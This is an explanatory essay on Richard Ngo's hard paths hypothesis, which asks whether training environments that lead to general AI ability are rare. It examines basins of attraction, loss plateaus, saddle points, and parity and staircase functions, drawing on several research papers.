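# The hard paths hypothesis: how training reaches general ability, and what that means for AI timelines

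## What the hard paths hypothesis claims

The hard paths hypothesis is the claim that few of the tasks and datasets on which people could train an AI system would readily lead it to general intelligence. Training on most of them would produce a system that does well at what it practised and at little else. Richard Ngo, who has worked at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, introduced the name in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), a post on the online forum LessWrong. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with general ability at about human level or above.) Ngo contrasted the hypothesis with the easy paths hypothesis, which holds that many environments would readily lead to general intelligence. He did not claim to know which is right, but he thought the hard paths hypothesis plausible enough to expect AGI later than he otherwise would have.

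Ngo remarks that people who forecast when AGI will arrive mostly look at computing power and algorithms. Both could improve for years without producing AGI if nobody had anything suitable to train models on.

### Parameters, loss and training environments

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A training algorithm sets these weights, rather than a programmer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, the algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, and the model learns its own internal features as a result, which for images range from edges to faces and objects. Most leading models use the same architecture, or design, called the transformer.

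The loss is a number that measures how bad the mistakes are. Gradient descent, the standard way to reduce it, works out in which direction a tiny change to all the parameters would lower the loss fastest, and takes a small step that way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L_E(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\eta$ for the step size, and $L_E$ for the loss on the training environment $E$. Stochastic gradient descent, the version usually used, estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. The rule is local, so a much better solution on the far side of a hill has no influence on the next step. It also depends only on $L_E$, so it doesn't reward competence at tasks outside $E$.

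Researchers often picture this as a landscape in which each point is a possible setting of the parameters and the height of the ground is the loss. Training is a walk downhill. A local minimum is a hollow from which every small step leads up, even if there is far lower ground elsewhere.

In this debate, a "training environment" is any data or tasks, with their feedback, on which a model trains, including a collection of text. In text prediction, the first and largest stage in building a language model, the model guesses each next word and gets a correction after every guess. In reinforcement learning, the model acts or writes an answer, then receives a reward for a good result or a penalty for a bad one. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. A long attempt may receive only one score, at the end, so feedback is much sparser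 than in text prediction. Developers of current systems generally use both methods.

Narrow skill is competence only at tasks like those in training, and a chess program is the usual example. General ability carries over to tasks very different from the ones trained on. In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo admitted that nobody has a precise account of general intelligence. He described it in several ways: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over weeks or months. He thought all of these require more than memorised rules of thumb, which can be enough in a narrow domain but not outside it.

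The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "general-purpose" AI by the variety of tasks a system can perform, and describes the abilities of such systems as "jagged", excellent on some hard tests and poor at some basic tasks. A system could perform a wide variety of tasks because it was trained on something close to each of them, which would make its ability a large bundle of narrow skills, or because its ability transfers from one task to another. The hard paths hypothesis is about ability that transfers.

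Forecasters often ask about transformative AI instead of AGI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution (Muehlhauser 2019, *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*). *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, adds that the term refers to effects on the world, while AGI refers to what a system can do. A collection of narrow systems might in principle be transformative, and in that case hard paths to general ability would delay AGI more than they delayed the transformation.

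### Ngo's two questions

Ngo considers an environment, a training algorithm, and a class of models that could implement an AGI with the right parameter values. He asks how much better the AGIs in that class would score than the other models, and how straightforward training's path to an AGI would be.

Let $G$ be the set of parameter settings in the landscape that amount to an AGI. Answering the first question only requires comparing the lowest loss inside $G$ with the lowest loss outside it. The second depends on whether the local slopes between the starting point and $G$ usually point toward $G$, and on how deep the hollows are where a model could get stuck along the way.

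Ngo defines the easy paths hypothesis as the claim that there are many environments where training can produce AGIs and where AGIs dramatically outperform everything else. The hard paths hypothesis is that environments which straightforwardly encourage general intelligence are rare, even among complex ones assembled from many separate tasks. If so, an environment would need particular features to keep models from settling into narrow skills. Ngo mentions a few that people had proposed, including realistic simulations, certain kinds of human feedback, and populations of agents that keep setting each other harder problems.

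Ngo treats the two hypotheses as ends of a spectrum. That seems right, though he puts no number on "rare", and there is no obvious way to choose one. Favourable environments are bound to be rare among all possible ones, because almost every conceivable dataset is useless noise. But a forecaster cares about the environments that capable people would actually try, and Ngo grants that AI researchers, unlike evolution, will design theirs deliberately.

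Easy paths require two things at once, so the hard paths hypothesis can be true if either one fails. In a summary for his Alignment Newsletter, which Ngo endorsed, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the hypothesis could hold even if an AGI were the best possible solution in most environments. Gradient descent changes a model in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest from its current state. If a narrow trick lowers the loss sooner than the beginnings of general ability do, training will favour the trick and may get stuck at a point where no further improvement leads to general ability. This answers a quick argument for easy paths. Even if a more intelligent system would predict text better, it doesn't follow that enough training on text must produce one.

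### Better, and reachable

Small experiments show all four combinations of answers. In these experiments, "general" means only that a solution works for a whole family of problems, rather than just the practised examples or the easy part of the task.

Three of the four come from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task in their study was a hidden list of eight numbers, $\mathbf{w}$. A transformer saw up to 16 examples of inputs $\mathbf{x}$ with outputs $y = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \text{noise}$, and had to predict each output from the examples before it, with its parameters frozen at test time. The researchers varied $M$, the number of different hidden lists in the training data. Two strategies compete in this set-up. A narrow one remembers the $M$ lists and averages them, weighting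 each by how well it fits the examples so far. A general one, ridge regression, computes an estimate from the examples directly,

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = (\mathbf{X}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{X} + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{X}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{y},$$

where $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ collect the inputs and outputs and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Ridge regression is the best strategy for lists that the model has never met. For any finite $M$, however, the narrow strategy has the lower training loss.

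With up to about 64 lists, the transformer learned the narrow strategy and did badly on new lists. Beyond a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 lists, further training data moved it towards ridge regression, even though this made its training score somewhat worse. With an unlimited supply of lists, ridge regression is optimal in training too, and earlier work that Raventós and colleagues cite found that transformers learn it.

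The remaining combination, a general solution that would win but that training misses, comes from Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*. They trained a transformer with two layers to multiply one four-digit number by another. Write the digits of the factors as $a_i$ and $b_j$, starting from the units. Digit $k$ of the product is then

$$c_k = \Big(\sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}\Big) \bmod 10,$$

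with $r_{k-1}$ the carry from the digit before. The middle digits are the awkward ones, since they combine the most partial products and inherit a chain of carries. Trained on questions and answers alone, the model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest, then the third-lowest, and never the four in between. The loss on those four stopped falling even though they were the only errors left to correct. Fewer than 1% of its answers were right.

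Bai and colleagues then trained the same kind of two-layer model on examples that spelled out the intermediate sums. They removed a few of these steps at each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. The model reached 100% accuracy, so the landscape had contained a solution all along.

| | Training ends at the general solution | Training ends elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **The general solution has the lower training loss** | Regression with an unlimited supply of tasks | Four-digit multiplication from questions and answers alone |
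| **The general solution does not have the lower training loss** | Regression with tens of thousands of tasks | Regression with up to about 64 tasks |

The two cells on the right show different kinds of failure. In multiplication, the model could not reach a solution that would have lowered its loss. In regression with few tasks, nothing obvious blocked the general solution. When Raventós and colleagues followed smaller transformers through training on up to about a thousand lists, the models came closest to ridge regression partway through and then moved towards the narrow strategy. More varied tasks would have helped these models, but an easier route to ridge regression would not.

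The lower left cell fits Ngo's framing poorly, because training there found a general solution that his first question would have ruled out. Weight decay, a form of regularisation that penalises large parameters, markedly lowered the number of tasks needed for this to happen, while adding layers or widening them raised it. Ngo had wondered whether regularisation could turn hard environments into easy ones, and thought the field knew little about it. Its effect in this toy case is some encouragement for easy paths, though unseen lists of eight numbers are very different from unseen kinds of work.

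### What the argument takes for granted

Ngo assumes an optimiser (the procedure that searches for good parameters) fairly similar to today's stochastic gradient descent. If the optimiser were perfect and always found the lowest point, the hills along the way would not matter and only his first question would remain. The multiplication model would succeed at once. But better optimisation only makes hard paths easier to follow; it does not make training favour general ability more. In the lower left cell of the table, the lowest point is the narrow strategy, so a perfect optimiser would find that instead. The transformer there generalised only because its training fell short of the optimum.

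He also assumes that models and training algorithms will have only weak built-in biases, so the environment determines most of what a model learns. He takes this from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay on the history of AI. Sutton argues that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built in their own understanding of the problem, which helped at first but later held them back, and general methods that could use more computation overtook them. Sutton still allows for some built-in structure, noting that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image.

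Strong biases can make a hard path easy. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) reports that 321 parameters are enough for multiplication if the designer lays out the partial products on a two-dimensional grid and has the model repeat a local operation across it. On this account, Bai and colleagues met difficulty because they fed the digits to a transformer in a single row. The two findings are compatible because, as Ngo says, whether an environment is hard depends on the model. But the grid was available only because people already understand long multiplication. Nobody understands general intelligence that well, and Ngo reads Sutton as giving reasons to doubt that researchers could build such an understanding into a model. He was less sure by 2022, when he told Filan that it was a very open question how much structure designers must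 supply and how much a system can learn for itself.

### Rare environments and hard stages

Ngo's hard paths hypothesis claims that few environments are favourable to the development of general ability. The phrase "hard paths" also suggests a claim that Ngo does not make, that the route to general ability passes through a sequence of difficult stages.

Favourable environments could be rare without there being a sequence of hard stages, and the reverse is also possible. If one unusual ingredient, such as the right kind of interaction between agents, were enough to start a smooth descent to general ability, favourable environments would be rare but there would be no sequence of hard stages. Conversely, the stages might be real but cause little trouble if developers could easily supply an intermediate task for each, as Bai and colleagues did for multiplication. If the difficulty is rarity, progress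 could be abrupt once somebody finds the right environment. A sequence of stages would more likely produce a series of stalls and advances, with a different remedy for each stall.

Ngo writes about paths, gradients and local minima. People might well restate his claim in terms of "narrow basins of attraction", an expression he doesn't use. A basin is the set of starting points from which training ends at a given solution. Restating the claim this way loses Ngo's comparison between environments, because a basin belongs to the landscape of only one.

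### Other reasons AGI might be far off

The hard paths hypothesis is independent of the view that AGI will come late because computing power is too scarce, and in one respect it is a rival explanation. Ngo's own case for AGI, as he gave it to Filan, starts from the claim that once neural networks use as much computation as a human brain, or all human brains combined, we need some specific reason to think they will still fall well short. A shortage of favourable environments would be such a reason.

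A reader of the 2020 post objected that environments were clearly not the bottleneck. Nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a Go simulator, and collecting the text was not the hard part of building GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. Ngo conceded that the case for a bottleneck was much weaker for the present than for the coming decades, but asked whether researchers with 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future would know what to train on to get much closer to AGI.

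A second view is that current architectures cannot represent general intelligence, whatever values their parameters take. Ngo assumes in his questions that some class of models can, so this view contradicts his starting point. Keeping the model fixed and changing what it trains on can sometimes distinguish this view from the hard paths hypothesis. For multiplication, the problem was the path, since the same two-layer design failed under one training regime and succeeded under the other. A twelve-layer model did no better than the small one under the regime that failed, which is also evidence against lack of size as the cause. That evidence is weaker because Bai and colleagues mention another team's two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% on direct training.

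Another view is that a conceptual insight is missing. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six areas where fundamental research has to succeed first, including continual learning, hierarchical planning and data efficiency. *Foom & Doom 1* expects a future kind of AI that is very different from language models, and estimates that it might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. Both treat the lack of a better algorithm as the main obstacle and the environment as secondary.

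The line is not always sharp, since the missing insight might be about what to train on. Generalisation is also among the six problems, and a failure to generalise could come from a defective algorithm or from data that didn't require anything more. The discussion under Ngo's post illustrated the disagreement with a thought experiment. Suppose transformers trained to predict text turn out to be unable to reason, and someone then trains a much better but equally general algorithm on the same text. Those who blame the algorithm expect the new system to reason. Shah and Ngo both expected that it probably would not, because the task had evidently not required reasoning, though Shah added that nobody yet knew whether transformers trained on text would fail.

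## What a basin of attraction is in neural network training

The idea of a basin comes from the study of dynamical systems, which are systems that change over time by a fixed rule. In neural network training, the rule is the training algorithm, and it changes the network's parameters.

The definition is cleanest under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L_E(\theta).$$

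Each starting point then has exactly one future. With $G$ standing for the parameter settings that amount to a general solution, the basin of $G$ is

$$B(G) = \{\theta_0 : \theta(t) \text{ approaches } G \text{ as } t \to \infty\}.$$

*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) defines the same thing for ordinary gradient descent and a single end point, under the name "global stable set".

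Real training takes finite steps on random batches of data, and it stops when the budget runs out. Two runs with identical starting weights can finish in different places because the data came in a different order. So there is no longer a sharp set of starting points, only a probability:

$$P_T(G) = \Pr\big[\theta_T \in G\big],$$

where $\theta_T$ is the model after $T$ steps, and the chance comes from the random initial weights and the random data order. For forecasting, this probability is the most useful meaning of "the size of a basin".

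A basin of attraction depends on the environment, which sets the landscape, and on the architecture, which sets the space that the landscape covers. It also depends on the optimiser and the compute budget $T$. The claim that general intelligence has a narrow basin is therefore incomplete unless it specifies all four. Ngo notes that his spectrum depends on the model class, the training algorithm and the optimiser, but he doesn't mention the compute budget, which also matters a good deal.

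### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$, and the slope of its loss is

$$L'(w) = w(w-2)(w-c), \qquad c > 4.$$

The slope is zero at the two minima, $w=0$ and $w=c$, and at the top of the barrier between them, $w=2$. If we set $L(0)=0$, integrating gives $L(c) = -c^3(c-4)/12$, so the minimum at $c$ is deeper. Adding a constant would keep the loss positive and change nothing else. Gradient flow takes every starting point below 2 to the shallow minimum and every starting point above 2 to the deep one.

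If the starting weight is drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), it has about a 2.3% chance of exceeding 2, so about 2.3% of runs reach the better solution. Raising $c$ from 5 to 6 moves the deep minimum from about 10 units below the shallow one to 36 units below, but the share of successful runs stays at about 2.3%. This is because a run follows only the slope at its current weight, and for a run that starts at $w=1$, that slope leads back to 0.

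The odds of success depend on where the barrier is relative to the starting weights. Only 0.13% of runs succeed with the barrier at 3, compared with nearly 16% with the barrier at 2 and a standard deviation of 2.

If each run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 2.3\%$, that chance is about 7% with three runs, 50% with 30 and 95% with 130. A developer needs only one success, because it can then easily copy the weights.

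A developer can easily train a tiny network thirty times, but may be able to afford only a few runs at full scale. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied toy models and partly re-initialised language models in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* because they considered many repetitions at large scale prohibitively expensive. With three runs, the developer in the example would usually miss the better minimum and not know it existed. Three failures would also be weak evidence that the minimum was unreachable, because even if each run had a 63% chance of success, all three would fail about 5% of the time.

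The example is too pessimistic in some respects. Developers try ideas on small models before starting a full-scale run, watch the run as it goes, and can return to an earlier checkpoint or change the data. Noise from random batches can also carry a run over a low barrier. And there is no reason to expect $p$ to stay the same as models grow.

### How much real runs differ

Zhao and colleagues measured something close to $P_T(G)$ by counting how many training runs succeeded. They trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, varying only the random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices), and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As the models became wider or deeper, the share of successes rose gradually, although the most common outcome switched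 abruptly from failure to success. One-layer models failed at every width because of a limit on what they can represent, so no choice of seed would have helped.

If larger models behave like this, then a basin that looks too small to reach at small scale may be quite large at full scale. That would help the developer with three runs, but only for skills that follow the pattern.

Another of their experiments is closer to the contrast between narrow and general solutions. They trained transformers from scratch to turn English statements into questions. Every question in the training data fitted both the correct rule, which follows the grammatical structure of the sentence, and a shallow rule based on word order. The rest of the data was a mixture of sentences that favoured one rule or the other. When 10% of these favoured the grammatical rule, some of the 80 runs scored 0% on test sentences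 on which the two rules give different answers, and others scored 80–100%. Even when all of them favoured the grammatical rule, some runs still learned the shallow one by chance.

Researchers call this path dependence: where a run finishes depends on accidents along the way. By itself it isn't evidence for hard paths. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied an image classifier during training, disturbed the copy's weights slightly, and then trained both on identical data in an identical order. Changing one weight at the very start was enough to make the two finish in different places. The same disturbances had much less effect only 0.5% of the way through training. Their test for "different places" was the barrier between two networks,

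$$\max_{0<a<1}\Big[L\big(a\theta+(1-a)\theta'\big) - aL(\theta) - (1-a)L(\theta')\Big],$$

which is how far the loss rises above what one would expect on the straight line from one to the other. But Kwok and colleagues chose the length of training so that the networks reached similar accuracy. The original and the copy differed in their internal features and hardly at all in how well they did the task. For the hard paths hypothesis, runs have to differ in ability, as they did in the grammar experiment.

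### Low, flat, wide and large

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training leads to a particular minimum or low-loss region. Kwok and colleagues instead use "basin" for a region of low loss in which the loss stays low along straight lines between networks. Other papers use it for a flat region around a minimum. A result about one of these is easy to mistake for a result about another.

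The flatness of a minimum describes the loss close to it and doesn't determine how far away training can start and still reach it. For example, the one-parameter losses $w^2$ and $w^4$ both have their minimum at $w=0$, with a loss of zero. In both cases, gradient flow converges to the minimum from every starting point, so the basin is the entire line. But $w^4$ is much flatter near the minimum. It stays below 0.0001 for all $w$ between −0.1 and 0.1, while $w^2$ stays that low only between −0.01 and 0.01.

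The local learning coefficient puts a number on this kind of flatness. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many parameter settings do the same thing. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

roughly, and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. It is 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$. For a network with $N$ parameters whose loss curves upward in every direction it is $N/2$, and flatter directions bring it down. Researchers use it to gauge how complex a network's solution is. A low value doesn't show that training is likely to find the solution.

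Another quantity is the volume of parameters that compute nearly the same function. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure how far they can move a trained network's parameters in random directions before its outputs change noticeably. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimated that a random draw of initial weights would have about a 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of landing in the trained network's neighbourhood.

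Ordinary training reached this network from an ordinary random start, so its basin may not be as narrow as that suggests. In a footnote, Scherlis and Belrose distinguish a region of uniformly low loss from a basin, which they define as everything that flows towards such a region. By this definition, a tiny region can have a big basin.

Volume could still predict where training ends up, an idea Scherlis and Belrose call the volume hypothesis. The strongest version is that the chance of training reaching a given low-loss solution is proportional to how much of parameter space that solution occupies. They think this is probably false for real networks, and find it more plausible that the rule holds between basins but not inside them. In one test, they used image classifiers "poisoned" with other researchers' methods, which train a network to answer well on the training images and badly on a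 separate set. The poisoned network fitted its training images but generalised badly, and its volume was smaller than a normal network's, as the hypothesis predicts. Scherlis and Belrose don't regard this as confirming any specific version.

If the volume hypothesis is right, it supports the easy paths side only where general ability is a simpler solution than a collection of narrow skills that fits the same data. That is plausible for a huge and varied environment but seems very doubtful for chess, since being good at chess is surely simpler than being good at everything.

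The measurements are also unreliable. Scherlis and Belrose show that the basic estimate of volume is almost always too small by millions of orders of magnitude, because random directions miss the few in which the region extends very far. Their improved method gives larger and therefore better estimates, but they don't know how close these are to the true volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that multiplying one layer's weights by some factor and dividing the next layer's by the same factor may change the measured volume, even though the network's behaviour stays the same.

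Measuring a basin in the original sense is even harder. *Perspective* (2017), a review that applies methods from the physics of molecules to machine learning, describes how to explore a basin by random walk. Each step requires a full minimisation to check that the walker is still inside the basin, which for a neural network would mean a training run per step. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the share of starting points around a given one that lead to the same trained behaviour. This share would be almost exactly the probability that training produces that behaviour, but they leave the estimate to future work. Until someone does it, the practical method is to count outcomes across seeds, which works only for models that need little enough compute to be trained many times.

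### Are models really stuck in local minima?

Ngo describes models getting stuck in local minima where they have only narrow skills. If he means this literally, older theory gives some reason to doubt it.

A point where the gradient is zero, called a critical point, is not always a local minimum. If the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, the point is a saddle, like the middle of a mountain pass. If a coin toss decided whether each direction curved up or down, the chance that every direction curved up would be about 1 in $10^{30}$ with 100 parameters, and large models have billions.

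Curvature isn't really a series of coin tosses, but results from statistical physics support a similar conclusion. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) reviews these results. In random functions of many variables, almost all critical points with a loss far above the global minimum are saddles, while local minima tend to be nearly as low as the global minimum. Dauphin and colleagues also searched for critical points in small networks trained on shrunken images, and found that those with higher loss had more downward directions, as the theory predicts. Nobody has shown that this carries over to a modern language model, whose loss is not a random function.

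Lee and colleagues proved that saddles rarely trap gradient descent for good. One of their examples is

$$f(x,y) = \tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac14 y^4 - \tfrac12 y^2,$$

with minima at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ and a saddle at the origin. Only starts exactly on the $x$-axis lead to the saddle, and a random start has zero probability of lying exactly on a line. Their theorem extends this to any smooth function whose saddles are all strict, meaning that each has at least one direction of downward curvature. From a random start, and with small enough steps, gradient descent then converges to a local minimum or runs off to infinity, with probability one. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the result to several related algorithms.

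The theorem applies to the one-parameter model above, where 97.7% of runs end at the worse minimum, so it doesn't guarantee a good one. It also requires the downward curvature, so it doesn't cover regions where the loss is completely flat.

Kwok and colleagues cite theoretical work and experiments, including two from 2018, suggesting that curved paths of low loss connect most or all minima. If so, the bottom of the landscape is one winding valley rather than many separate hollows. A narrow solution and a general one might both lie along it, but if the valley floor is level, gradient descent has no slope to move it from one to the other.

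### Plateaus

Gradient descent escapes from strict saddles eventually, but it can take a very long time. Near the saddle in the example, the distance $y$ from the $x$-axis grows as $dy/dt = \kappa y$, where $\kappa$ is the strength of the downward curvature. So

$$y(t) = y_0\, e^{\kappa t}, \qquad t_{\text{escape}} \approx \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{1}{|y_0|}.$$

In the example $\kappa = 1$, and a run that starts a millionth of a unit from the axis takes about 14 units of time to escape. If the curvature is a thousand times weaker, escape takes about 14,000. The loss hardly changes for most of that time, and Dauphin and colleagues note that such a plateau can easily be mistaken for a local minimum.

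Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) proved in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* that escape can take exponentially long, even with natural random starts and well-behaved functions. Adding random noise reduces this to polynomial time, which is far more manageable. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) also cautions that results like Lee and colleagues' guarantee convergence but not fast convergence.

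For some problems, there are estimates of how long the plateau lasts. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) considers a network that must find a handful of relevant inputs among $d$ candidates. If it has to find $k$ of them at once, with $k$ at least 2, the plateau lasts about $d^{\,k-1}$ steps. With 100 candidates, that means about a hundred steps for a pair and a million for a group of four. The plateau is shorter if simpler patterns in the data reveal the inputs a few at a time, as in so-called staircase functions. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of this estimate for two-layer networks under special conditions, and conjecture that it holds more widely.

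Language models show something similar. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence. In runs that learned the task, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next, at a different time in each run. Some of the smaller models had not learned it by the end of training. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

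Baherwani and colleagues also looked for the cause of these jumps. In a transformer, attention patterns determine which earlier words feed into each prediction. Copying these patterns from a model just after a jump into the model just before it immediately recovered most of the new ability. In an artificial task where each of 16 output bits depended on three input bits, the loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the network found the right inputs for one of the outputs. Biasing its attention towards the right inputs made learning smooth and almost instant. This suggests that the network could already do the computation, and that nearly all of the training time went on finding the relevant inputs.

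Researchers have not settled how far saddle theory explains this. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) objects that the theoretical results for transformers assume simplified attention and starting weights close to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI systems work internally, likewise finds that the connection to realistic transformers is not yet fully established. But the plateaus do appear in measurements, whatever causes them.

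In very large networks, a hard path is probably better pictured as a long plateau than as a deep hole, because bad local minima are rare in theory and plateaus do occur in real training. A plateau also explains how a solution can be reachable in principle but missing from every model trained so far. The small Pythia models that "never" learned to continue the sequence stopped training at step 143,000, and some of them might have learned it by step 300,000.

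### Three ways a path can be hard

If a run that reaches $G$ stays there, the probability that training succeeds within the budget splits into two factors:

$$P_T(G) = \Pr[\text{ever reaches } G] \times \Pr[\text{reaches } G \text{ by step } T \mid \text{ever reaches } G].$$

A small basin makes the first factor small. Most runs settle somewhere else, and training them for longer wastes money. The developer needs more runs, or different starting weights.

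A long plateau makes the second factor small. New seeds may help little in this case, because nearly every run would succeed with enough steps. More compute helps, and so does anything that steepens the slope, such as starting with easier examples. The extreme case is a reinforcement learning task on which every attempt scores zero, so there is no slope.

The third difficulty is that nothing in the training signal favours generality. This was true of Raventós and colleagues' regression with few tasks, where the narrow strategy had the lower loss. In the grammar experiment, the questions fitted both rules, so a run could learn the right one only from the other sentences or by luck. The dependable remedy is to train in a different environment. Running more seeds may produce a general solution by chance, but the training loss won't show which run found it, so someone has to test for it separately.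 More compute can even make things worse, as it did for the regression models that came close to the general strategy and then moved away from it.

It can be hard to tell which difficulty is holding up training. We can rule out a missing signal for Bai and colleagues' multiplication model, because the solution it missed would have lowered the loss. It is less clear whether the model was in a small hollow or on a very long plateau, because a flat loss curve fits both.

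The outcome also depends on where training starts, which need not be random. In the one-parameter model, a run that begins at $w=3$ always finds the deep minimum. Ngo makes a similar suggestion about AGI in a speculative post on training it in safer settings. He supposes that competition between many agents might be the easiest but most dangerous way to produce general intelligence, and that training a model to answer questions might be the safest but hardest. He guesses that the safer settings are mainly harder to get started in. An agent that is already fairly intelligent explores better, so it is less hindered when rewards are rare, and developers could move it to a safer setting without slowing its progress much.

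If Ngo is right, an environment could be useless for training a randomly initialised network but work well for a model that already has some general ability, so developers would need a favourable environment only for the first part of training. Ngo was very unsure about this and had no experiment to support it. He proposed an experiment that researchers could already run: testing whether language models turn out better if they are first trained in a simulated world.

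## How intermediate patterns in data decide what a network learns

Small mathematical problems show exactly how learning one thing can make it possible to learn another. As with four-digit multiplication, gradient descent may not find a solution, even one the network could represent, unless the training data also contain easier patterns that lead up to it.

### Parity functions

The standard example is the parity function. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, every one of them +1 or −1 at random, and the right answer is the product of $k$ of them:

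$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

Here $S$ is the set of relevant inputs. The network has to work out from examples which inputs are in it.

Finding most of the relevant inputs to a parity doesn't help a network predict it. Suppose ten inputs are relevant and a network has found nine of them. The product of those nine matches the right answer half the time, because the tenth input is equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$. Nine irrelevant inputs would do just as well. More generally, the average of $\chi_S(x)\,\chi_{S'}(x)$ is zero whenever $S$ and $S'$ differ, even by one input.

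Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this does to the gradient. Fix the network's weights at any values $\mathbf{w}$, and let the set $S$ be equally likely to be any of the $2^d$ possible subsets. The variance of the gradient across those subsets is at most

$$\frac{G(\mathbf{w})^2}{2^d},$$

where $G(\mathbf{w})$ measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 30 inputs, $2^d$ is about a billion, so the gradient is practically the same whichever parity the network is supposed to learn. This holds for any architecture. In their experiment, the hidden layer was ten times as wide as the input, which is more than enough to represent any parity. At around 30 inputs the network never got beyond chance in a reasonable time.

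The bound doesn't quite prove that training must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) does prove that training fails with a tiny amount of random noise, or with limited memory of each example. It also claims that carefully chosen starting weights can get around the problem. The difficulty is specific to the way networks normally learn, since the examples contain enough information for Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, to find $S$ from slightly more than $d$ of them.

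Gradient descent can learn a parity if only a few inputs are relevant. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four inputs out of at most 30, and every kind succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least some runs. The loss stayed flat for most of that time, while the gradient slowly strengthened the right weights without visibly reducing the error. If the networks had been searching at random, a few of the million runs in one test should have succeeded early, but none did.

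### Staircase functions

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied a function that contains a long parity together with all the shorter ones leading up to it:

$$S_k(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_k.$$

The experiment used 30 inputs and $k = 10$, and trained the same network on either the whole staircase or its last term alone. The network was a ResNet (a design with shortcut connections between layers) with five layers of width 40. With the same settings, it learned the whole staircase to nearly zero error but learned nothing when trained on the last term alone.

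The reason is that multiplying the staircase by one input and averaging gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for every other input, so the gradient picks out $x_1$ immediately. Once the network computes $x_1$, it can reach the next term by finding one more input, $x_2$, instead of a pair. The product $x_1x_2$ then makes $x_1x_2x_3$ easy to find in the same way. Abbe and colleagues tracked how much of each product was present in the network's output. The products appeared in order of length, ending with the product of all ten inputs. When they trained a network on that last product alone, none of the products appeared.

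The comparison slightly favors the staircase, because the two networks had different targets. The shorter products are part of the staircase's target, so a network that has learned only some of them already has a lower error. Still, the staircase was far easier to learn, even though it contains the whole lone parity plus the shorter products.

Abbe and colleagues also proved that networks can learn, in polynomial time, any function in which each product of two or more inputs can be formed by adding one input to another of the function's products. The proof applies to an unusual network with sparse random connections, trained one layer at a time, so the only evidence for the ResNet is the experiment.

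### Leap complexity

What if some of the steps are missing? In their 2023 paper, Abbe and colleagues defined a measure for this, called the leap. Write the function as a sum of products, and let the network meet the products in whatever order is most convenient. Each product may bring in inputs that no earlier product contained. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that ever arrive at once, under the best ordering $\pi$:

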